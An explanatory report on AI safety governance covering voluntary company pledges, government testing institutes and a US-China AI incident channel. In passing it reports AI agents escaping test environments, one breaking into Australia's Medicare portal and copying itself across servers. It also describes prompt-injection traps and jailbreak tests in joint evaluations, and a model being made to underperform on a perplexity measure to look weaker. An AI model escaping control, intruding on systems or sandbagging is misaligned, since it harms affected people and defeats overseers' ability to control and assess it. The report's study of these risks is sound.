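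The phrase "as appropriate" weakens several of the companies' other promises, including those to assess risks before and during training and to take advice from their home governments. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) proposes a more exact version. A developer would disclose its training cluster's location, owner and computing power, its security measures, who will test the model and how many weeks they will have.

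### What companies published

By March 2025, 14 of the 20 signatories had published a policy or similar document, but none of the Chinese signatories had. METR (2025), an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, found nine new policies in addition to the three it had already analysed from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It also noted similar documents from IBM and Samsung.

The companies' safety frameworks were weak. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Lily Stelling and colleagues at the French non-profit SaferAI, scored twelve of them against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored 52%. Almost none of the frameworks quantified how much risk the company would accept or specified what level of capability would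 make it pause development, though these were among the main things the companies had promised in Seoul.

SaferAI favours strict rules, and another assessor might have chosen easier criteria. The study also graded documents, and a company may be more or less careful in practice than its documents suggest. In a 2025 study, Jennifer Wang and colleagues tried to measure conduct instead, scoring the public behaviour of 16 companies against a similar set of pledges that companies had made to the White House. The average company earned about half the available marks, but only 17% for protecting model weights. The 17% figure is probably too low, because companies have good reason to keep some security measures secret.

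Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 shows how hard it is to establish a breach of the Seoul commitments. The company published its first safety documentation for the model about three weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of violating the commitments, and Google replied that it was honouring them. Both sides could defend their reading because the commitments set no deadline for reporting on an individual model. The United Nations panel noted that outside verification was still missing in mid-2026.

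### The Paris Call of November 2026

Macron returned to the subject of AI safety on 9 November 2026, when about 50 leaders, executives and researchers met in Paris and by video. The meeting produced the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), a political declaration that companies signed alongside governments.

The first signatories of the Paris declaration on AI safety and security were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). The declaration is open to others. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, also lists Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits one of the companies, Sakana AI. US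 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*.

In the most useful promise, developers commit to mechanisms that can stop a model they control, "including during training and internal use". That wording would cover the internal agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal. The developers also agree to disclose their models' known risks, and the signatories together agree to publish evaluation results in a standard format.

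Other promises are looser. Developers will support outside testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and consistent with existing arrangements, so a company that allows little testing now could carry on as before. The signatories support rapid alerts about incidents and "recognize the value" of sharing information on serious cases, but they have not agreed on a deadline for companies to warn an affected country. They also promise strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. This adds little to existing law in the EU and requires very little in the United States, where the federal government has set no binding safety standard for frontier models.

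The Call sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The French and Dutch copies list verification among the priorities but do not explain who would verify what, and the Canadian copy omits the word. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the Call is too weak. The Call does give later negotiators something to build on. For example, the signatories see value in aligning how they classify incidents, though they have not agreed to do it. Alignment matters because governments can hardly exchange warnings about "serious" incidents if they mean different things by the word.

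In early December, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI signed a newer and even vaguer pledge, the ten Dumfries House Principles, which grew out of a meeting with King Charles III. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that the companies promised models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design", but adds that it is unclear whether the principles are binding.

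### Anthropic's delay

Some developers have gone further on their own. In November 2026, Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explaining that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

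In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated a median delay to dangerous capabilities of only two to three days, about 6% of the six weeks, though the group thinks this is slightly too low. The delay is short mainly because Anthropic did not stop its research. Its staff can keep improving their methods while they wait, and the run that starts in January will benefit.

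The two assessments are compatible because a company can lose customers by releasing a product late even if the technology as a whole is barely delayed. The amount of business a company loses from a delay is therefore a poor guide to how much the delay improves safety.

Lifland expects more from a second measure. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop the next ones. If it kept doing this as AI took over more of its research, the median delay would be about two weeks for AI that can fully automate AI research and about four weeks for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. The wait applies to each new model, so the delays add up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also proposes legislation with a waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that this would delay the two milestones by about two months and three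 and a half to five months, respectively, on the generous assumption that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. All these delay estimates come from one model of AI progress, with wide uncertainty.

Amodei and Lifland disagree about how much time is needed to make AI safe. Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks very small, and rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so in Lifland's view slowing down at home is not enough, and the United States probably needs an agreement with China.

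### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed limits that developers could share on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each limit, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The education researcher Stephen Downes (2026), in a piece also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the statement "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits".

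OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already suggested perplexity as a measure for such limits. Before each token of a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of 1/8 has a loss of 2.08 and a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing at random among eight options. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would be a minimum perplexity that developers agreed to stay above for the time being.

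Unlike a compute threshold, a perplexity limit doesn't go out of date when better methods reduce the computation a model needs. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) made a similar point. Pachocki also published OpenAI's own figures, although competitors can use them to judge the company's progress.

Perplexity is hard to compare across companies because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 3,000. One divides the passage into 1,300 tokens, for a loss of 2.31 per token and a perplexity of 10. The other divides it into 1,500 tokens, for a loss of 2 per token and a perplexity of 7.4. A rule against perplexities below 8 would ban the second model and allow the first. Measuring loss per character on an agreed text would solve this problem, but someone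 would have to keep the text secret so that nobody could train on it.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's figures in return. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he objects that perplexity does not reflect reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model learns by trial and error to solve problems and write code. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). Under a limit on pretraining alone, developers would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. They could also use the time to find better training methods, as Anthropic can during its delay.

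Developers could also cheat. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that an extremely capable model could be made never to use the letter Z, so that it would predict ordinary text badly and appear weaker than it was. They still consider a perplexity limit worthwhile as one part of a larger scheme, though less effective than other proposals. Lifland prefers a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research. Kaplan's objection seems more serious, because a shift to reinforcement learning would break no rule, whereas an outside tester with access to the model might notice the missing letter.

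### The antitrust problem

An agreement among AI companies to slow development could be illegal. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to produce less or to delay products, since customers then pay more or wait longer. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed not to train models beyond a certain limit, a court might treat the agreement as a violation. In the United States, customers who prove that such an agreement harmed them can recover three times their losses.

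A safety motive may not be enough of a defence under competition law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, which the society had defended by arguing that low bids lead to dangerous buildings. The Court held that Congress had already decided in favour of competition and that an industry could not overrule that decision. Companies can also use a technical agreement to do less for the public. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. A pact on AI safety could similarly become an agreement not to exceed the minimum.

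The law leaves companies free to act alone. Kaplan describes Pachocki's limits as something laboratories could adopt "individually", and Amodei calls Anthropic's steps unilateral. But a company in a prisoner's dilemma needs assurance that its rivals will do the same, and acting alone doesn't provide it. Unilateral promises are therefore the weakest in practice, even though they are the safest legally. Congress could solve the problem by setting the limit itself or by exempting a narrow kind of agreement. Sharing test results and incident reports is less risky than agreeing on a pace, as long as companies don't use the meetings to coordinate launches.

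### When a pledge changes conduct

Publicity works best when a company has promised something visible by a certain date. By the end of the Bletchley summit, four leading developers had agreed to let governments test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not given Britain's new testing institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Companies did better on the Seoul promise to publish a framework, which 14 of 20 had done within ten months. Anyone could check whether a framework was online, but the missing tests became known only because journalists asked.

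Companies may also copy a safety practice that helps a competitor recruit. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asks people who join because of a particular safety practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and reports that those companies soon take more interest in it. His account flatters the company, but the effect is plausible as long as skilled researchers are scarce and many of them worry about safety. Competition for recruits would do little to spread a precaution they never hear about.

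The Seoul commitments have probably had their largest effect through legislation. The EU's Code of Practice and California's SB 53 both require the kind of framework that companies had promised to write. Companies have a harder time opposing a law that requires something they already do. A large developer in California that ignores its own framework now risks a fine, and if it weakens the framework, it has to publish the change and the reasons for it.

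Pledges are least reliable when keeping them would let a competitor get ahead. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework so that it could relax its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable ones. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise to stop training if its safety measures fell behind, arguing that there was little point in stopping alone while others continued. Both companies had promised in Seoul not to develop a model whose risks they couldn't control, and that promise had no exception for competition. Google, Meta and the Chinese companies have not signed the Paris Call, so its signatories can also excuse breaking it by pointing to competitors that never signed.

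Government pressure may make up for some of this, even without a law. The White House has given the companies behind its Joint Commitment until 31 December to set up internal safety teams and find outside evaluators, and until 31 January 2027 to create independent review committees. LaCasse found no penalty for missing these dates, but it will be easy to see which companies have met them.

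## The network of government AI testing institutes

A company's safety pledge is easier to trust if outsiders can test its models. AI safety institutes do this testing for governments. Their staff give a model tasks that would reveal a dangerous ability, such as breaking into a simulated network, and record how often it succeeds. They also try to get past its safeguards. Britain and the United States announced the first two institutes in November 2023, around the time of the Bletchley summit.

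An institute can test an open-weight model without the developer's permission, as the American one did in 2025 with models from DeepSeek. It needs that permission to test a closed model before release. The developer usually keeps the weights on its own servers and lets the testers send requests to the unreleased version. For some tests it also switches off the safeguards, because testers can't tell from a refusal whether the model could have done the task. These tests indicate what a criminal could do with the model if the safeguards failed or someone stole the weights.

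### The British and American institutes

The UK AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. Both had "Safety" in their names until 2025.

Britain put an initial £100 million into the task force that became its AI Security Institute, while Congress provided up to $10 million to set up the American institute. These sums cover different periods and are not current budgets. The British institute has also had a much larger team, with more than 100 technical staff by 2025. In an early account of its work, it reported that it had published its testing software, carried out several pre-deployment tests and begun joint testing with the United States.

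Neither government gave its institute the legal power to demand a model. CAISI relies on agreements with developers, and made its first with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. According to Tanner and colleagues, it announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, covering pre-deployment evaluation. Their list, which dates from August, does not include Meta.

The American arrangements became less clear in June, when Executive Order 14409 set up a separate voluntary scheme for early access to models. The Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency lead the scheme, while NIST is only consulted. Tanner and colleagues could not tell whether the scheme would use CAISI's tests or run alongside them. If it runs alongside, a developer may have to deal with two groups of government testers before a launch.

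### The network and China's position

Governments at the Seoul summit in May 2024 agreed to connect their institutes. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) urged them to settle the network's goals, deliverables and timelines. The network held its first meeting in San Francisco that November, with the United States as chair. It has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

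Before the network launched, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) suggested that members agree on what a company's safety framework should contain. The network has concentrated on measurement instead. In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain took over as coordinator, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

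The narrower purpose has probably helped keep the United States in the network, because the Trump administration opposes most international rules on AI but supports better measurement. It also means the network has no common position on how much risk is acceptable.

China is not a member of the network. Several Chinese research bodies formed a counterpart to the institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, in February 2025. In July 2026 a Chinese state research academy invited organisations worldwide to pool their testing capacity and benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. Participants in a policy discussion that month thought the United States and China might adopt different standards for AI agents, according to a summary by Tanner and colleagues. Network members can test Chinese open-weight models, but they have no comparable way to examine a closed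 Chinese model before its release.

### One model, three scores

The network's first joint exercise, in October and November 2024, showed how easily competent testers can disagree. The American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same open-weight model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on two public benchmarks, one of school maths problems and one of reading comprehension. The reading benchmark includes some questions that the text does not answer, to see whether the model makes something up. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives the scores, in per cent.

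| Test | Singapore | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, before correction | 89.9 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| Maths, after correction | 96.2 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| Reading comprehension | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

In maths, all three teams showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, but their scores differed by up to 6.5 percentage points. The teams compared code and output logs and found two causes. Their software extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways, and they had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning. After they corrected these differences, the largest gap was 1.6 points.

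The gap in reading comprehension came from the teams' deliberate choices. The American team asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time refining its instructions, while the other two used basic instructions. The British and American teams each reported a margin of error below half a point, but these margins cover only chance variation within one method. They don't account for the nine points that another method would add to the score.

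Both methods are valid. Basic instructions may show what a casual user will get, while refined ones come closer to showing the most the model can do. Tests for dangerous abilities should use refined instructions, because a determined attacker will too. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), the network's first best-practice guide, makes a similar distinction. It says that testers should always score answers in the same way but may need to prompt each model differently to bring out its best performance.

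### Ten languages and an AI judge

The American team also tested Llama in 14 languages and found that it did best in English and far worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. The second joint exercise therefore tested whether safeguards work outside English. Singapore ran the tests on two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards).

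*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports results for two models without revealing which is which. Native speakers judged 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable on average, and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were generally a little weaker outside English, and weakest against jailbreaking. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model gave acceptable answers to only about half of the jailbreaking prompts. On privacy, however, English scored 8 to 14 points below the best other language.

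The institutes had a third AI model grade the same answers to test whether AI could replace human graders. Its grades differed from the human grades on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. In the most common disagreement, the tested model opened with a warning but then gave harmful information, and the AI grader rated the answer as safe because of the warning. An institute that relied only on the AI grader would therefore tend to overestimate a model's safety.

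Some disagreements came from differences in national law. The Canadian team, which handled Cantonese, pointed out that T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, so a prompt meant to test whether the model would violate copyright was harmless there. Two institutes could disagree about which answer to such a prompt should pass even if the translation were perfect.

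In the cybersecurity part of the same exercise, Britain ran Mistral Large on two benchmarks. One produced 800 samples (40 tasks in two languages, with ten attempts each) and the other produced 130,000 (13,000 prompts, with ten attempts each). This time the institutes agreed on prompts and software beforehand, which made the results quicker to review, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025).

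### Testing agents

Agents proved harder to test than chatbots. In the third exercise, two agents each received 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools such as email and file search. Some tasks were plainly fraudulent, while others were innocent but contained a trap, such as a file with hidden instructions to send someone private data. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports average pass rates of about 46% for the larger agent and 23% for the smaller one, well below the scores in the chatbot exercise.

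These low rates exaggerate the danger because an agent also failed if it refused an innocent task or could not operate the tools. In English, such failures occurred on about 30% of the innocent tasks. The samples were also small. With 156 tasks and a pass rate of 46%, the standard error is √(0.46 × 0.54 ÷ 156), or 4 percentage points, so the 95% margin is about 8 points either way. A five-point gap between two languages could easily be due to chance. The AI judges did worse than before, disagreeing with people on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language.

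Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested the hacking ability of two open models under different settings. The choice of benchmark affected success far more than changes to the prompt or tools did. On one benchmark, one model solved 45 of 79 tasks in some attempts but not others, so a single attempt would have been unreliable for more than half the tasks. Increasing the number of attempts from five to ten did little to reduce the uncertainty further.

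The United States was not among the named participants in this exercise, although the testers used CAISI's version of one benchmark. The network's July 2026 guide does not cover attempts to break safeguards, studies of how much a model helps a human user, or the extra problems of testing agents. Members plan to work on agents next, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

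### The British test of December 2026

A single well-equipped institute can move faster than the network of institutes. On 1 December 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had compromised Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network, in every completed run without human help. The institute had spent five months building Zero Energy and had not deliberately left a way in (AI Security Institute, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026; Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026).

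| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve attempts, so its true success rate under these conditions is probably above 78%, though not necessarily 100%. A model with a 78% success rate would have about a 5% chance of succeeding twelve times in a row (0.78^12 ≈ 0.05). In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had been the first model to complete an easier test, a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. It succeeded in three of ten attempts, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*.

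The test conditions favoured the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that OpenAI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. A member of the public who tried the same thing with the released version would face all the safeguards, and a real company might notice the attack. But safeguards can fail, and many real networks have weaker protection than Zero Energy.

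The finding supports OpenAI's view that both models reach its "Critical" threshold for hacking. OpenAI defines that threshold roughly as the ability to attack many well-defended real systems without human help. Because the institute and OpenAI agreed, the episode does not show what would happen if the institute found a danger that the company denied. The company could refuse access to its next model, so an institute that depends on its goodwill has some reason to avoid a public dispute.

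### Who can act on a finding

The British institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. OpenAI launched the model within about a week, and the public learned the result about two weeks later. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by urging organisations to reassess their defences, which is useful advice but does not restrict the model. The institute can warn the developer privately before a launch and ask for stronger safeguards, but the company decides how to respond.

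CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, which has more direct power, as its action against Anthropic in June showed. One part of the department could therefore find a danger in a model and another could stop foreign access to it, although no published rule connects the two. The EU's AI Office is unusual among the network's members because it can both evaluate and restrict models on the European market.

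Developers negotiate access to their models with individual governments, so joining the network does not give an institute the access that Britain and America have. The network's joint exercises relied mostly on open-weight models, which any member could have tested alone. Most governments have no access agreement and must wait for others to publish test results. By then, attackers may already be using the model against their hospitals and banks.

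### Accepting each other's tests

Mutual recognition would let one government rely on another's tests instead of repeating them, as already happens in chemical safety. Since 1981, members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, have accepted safety data from one another's laboratories if the laboratories follow common test guidelines and pass government inspections. Each country still decides for itself whether to allow a chemical.

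The joint exercises did some of the groundwork for AI, because a government can trust a foreign laboratory more easily after both have tested the same model and explained any differences in their results. But unlike a chemical, an AI model can change within days of a test if its developer updates it or alters its safeguards. An agreement would have to specify which version it covered and when the developer had to test again. It would also have to protect secrets. In a paper for the network, Canada's institute argued that testers should disclose as much as possible about their methods but withhold details that could help someone build a weapon or train a model to pass the test. A government might then have to accept a result without seeing the test questions. The network's guide makes results easier to compare but does not oblige any government to accept them.

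Tests before release will miss some dangers, so there are also proposals for governments to share accident reports. At a session in Delhi in February 2026, OECD Secretary-General Mathias Cormann called for more sharing of information on AI failures and near misses, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026). Participants discussed whether such sharing could grow into an international incident response centre. By then, 25 organisations in nine countries had filed reports under the G7's Hiroshima process, but those reports mainly describe how companies manage risk.

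A shared system would need common definitions, and some already exist. Tanner and colleagues report that California and New York have coordinated theirs, and the OECD has a classification that more countries could adopt. Reports of near misses would be the hardest to collect. When an agent breaks out of a test environment but does no damage, no victim will complain, and the developer may be the only one who knows.

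## The United States and China dialogue and AI incident channel

The United States and China train most frontier models, but China is outside the network of testing institutes, so the two countries deal with each other on AI risk mainly through direct talks. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Each government published its own short version of the agreement, and neither explained how the channel would work.

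### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping had agreed to them. The American team came from the White House and the State Department, and a foreign ministry official led the Chinese team. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on technology. The two sides issued no joint statement and did not hold a second round before Biden left office.

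In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. The commitment covers only that decision, so an AI system could still analyse the radar data that persuades a president to launch. Neither side offered the other a way to check compliance.

Trump and Xi met in Beijing on 14 and 15 May 2026. Around that time, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors, according to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's essay *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026). Fudan University (2026) credited the meeting with moving AI into a "more pragmatic framework" for dialogue. But Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S.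 Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, called the result a "mutually useful ambiguity" because the two governments used the same phrases to mean different things.

The talks became more specific in New York on 20 September, when Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang at JPMorgan's headquarters. Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). China did not initially say whether it accepted. Its commerce ministry described the meeting as the countries' first dialogue on AI, although they had already discussed AI in Geneva.

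China accepted within days. Xi paid a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, and both governments then announced the dialogue and the incident channel. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists them together as the seventh of eight outcomes. The Chinese list also includes a plan for the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

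The leaders met again for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. In China's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for closer communication and coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. The account does not mention the session of the new dialogue that both governments had promised for November, or any progress on the incident channel.

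### What both governments confirm

The White House and China's State Council issued almost identical announcements in September, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" with its next exchange "by November 2026", while the State Council announced an "AI Dialogue" with its next exchange "in November 2026". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, the two sides had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. The disagreement over the name is harmless, but it is a reason for caution about other agreements that only one side has reported.

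The most important of these is about weapons. On 20 November, the day after Shenzhen, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). China's account of the meeting includes Xi's general call for human control but no agreement on military decisions.

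| Point | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons (2024) | Confirmed | Confirmed |
| Protocol to keep advanced models from terrorists (May 2026) | Bessent, on television | Not among the September outcomes |
| Dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI (September 2026) | Confirmed | Confirmed |
| Channel for AI incidents (September 2026) | Confirmed | Confirmed |
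| Exchange of methods for testing models before release | Bessent "expected" it | Not in the September or Shenzhen accounts |
| Humans in military decisions (November 2026) | Bessent, on television | Only a general call for human control |

Bessent also described the military agreement in three ways in one interview. He applied it first to any military decision, then to "major military actions", and finally to the launch of a major military operation. If a general ordered an attack and a swarm of drones then picked its own targets, that would break the agreement as he first described it but comply with his last description. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

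### How a warning could reduce harm

The simplest use of an incident channel is early warning. Suppose an American company notices that its agent has escaped from a test and entered the network of a hospital in Chengdu. The company tells the US government, and an American official tells a Chinese counterpart which addresses the agent is using and how it got in. The hospital can then block the agent and look for damage. Without the warning, its staff might not learn of the intrusion for weeks, as happened at Australia's Medicare agency.

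A warning could also prevent a government from mistaking an accident for an attack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Chinese engineers find an AI agent in the controls of a power grid and trace it to American servers. Officials in Beijing think there is a 30% chance that it was a deliberate attack and a 70% chance that it was an accident. They also believe that the United States would send a prompt warning after 80% of accidents and a false one to disguise 10% of attacks. Receiving a warning would lower their estimate of the chance of an attack to (0.3 × 0.1) ÷ (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.8), or about 5%, while receiving none would raise it to (0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2), or about 66%.

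The warning helps only because Beijing thinks false warnings are rare. If Beijing expected a false warning after 80% of attacks as well, a message from Washington would leave its estimate at 30%. A channel therefore needs a record of honest use, preferably in minor incidents, before anyone can rely on it in a major one.

Silence is the more worrying part of the example, because the US government can't report an accident it hasn't heard about. OpenAI's security team had recorded the Medicare breach four weeks before the company told Australia. American officials might learn of accidents so late that they could promptly warn China about only 20% of them. If China knew this, silence would raise its estimate of the chance of an attack to only 33%. If it still expected warnings after 80% of accidents, the same silence would raise its estimate to 66%. A channel could therefore make a crisis worse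 if it led China to expect more warnings than the US could give.

Some incidents would need action in both countries. If an agent had copied itself to servers in Virginia and Guangdong, each government could order machines on its own territory to be shut down, but if only one acted, a working copy might remain in the other country. Defenders in one country may also need tools from the other. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the United Nations Security Council that the safeguards of closed American models had blocked his team when it tried to use them against OpenAI's escaped agent. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the team defended itself with an open model from China instead.

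### What the governments have not defined

Neither government has said what counts as an incident. Bessent's original proposal covered national security events, which might have excluded the Medicare breach, since Australia's prime minister considered its direct effects minor. GCSP's essay suggests a broader definition for general use, which includes stolen model weights, autonomous cyberattacks that cause harm, failed biological safeguards, deception that gets past safety measures, and significant loss of control.

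That list would suit a national regulator better than two rivals. If someone stole the weights of an American model, China would be a leading suspect. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports that before the summit Michael Kratsios, who advises Trump on science, alleged that organisations in China were trying to steal frontier AI on an industrial scale. Washington would be very unlikely to use the channel to tell Beijing which laboratory had lost its weights and how. An agreed list would probably have to start with accidents that neither side wants, such as an escaped agent or a model that helped a terrorist group.

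It is also unclear who would answer an alert. Diplomats and security officials handled the Geneva talks, but since September the Treasury secretary and a vice premier responsible for trade have led the work. They have the leaders' attention, which matters a lot in both systems, but they do not run cyber defence. A trade official who received an alert at night would still have to reach someone who could shut down a server.

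Disclosure is harder still because a useful alert about an escaped agent has to explain how the agent broke in, and that explanation may describe a flaw in software that both countries use. The receiving government could repair its own systems and then exploit the flaw elsewhere. The sender could delay the alert for a few days while the software's maker writes a patch, but the victim would remain exposed in the meantime. A workable rule might be to send the agent's network addresses and behaviour at once, and the technical details of the flaw once a patch is available.

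The announcements also don't require either side to send an alert or to act on one it receives. They leave open whether the recipient would have to confirm receipt, share its own logs or hold off from retaliation while the two sides investigate. Berkowitz reported at the time that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

### The 1963 hotline and the 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement

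Commentators have compared the AI channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow, a link that carried written messages rather than calls. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the US government took nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. In June 1963 the two countries agreed to set up the link using teleprinters, machines that send typed text. They chose writing because it gave translators time to work and reduced the risk that a leader would say something rash.

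The hotline between Washington and Moscow worked partly because of routine procedures. The 1963 memorandum required each government to keep its end running and to deliver every message promptly to its leader. Operators tested the line every hour, so both governments could be confident it would work in a crisis. It proved useful in June 1967, when Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty, during the Six-Day War. President Lyndon Johnson sent aircraft to investigate and used the hotline to tell Moscow that this was their only purpose, since Soviet commanders might otherwise have thought the United States was joining the war.

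The 1963 memorandum set up a direct line between the United States and the Soviet Union but did not require either to use it. In 1971 they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. The September 2026 announcements more closely resemble the 1963 memorandum, because the United States and China both want a line but neither has yet promised to report any specific kind of incident over it.

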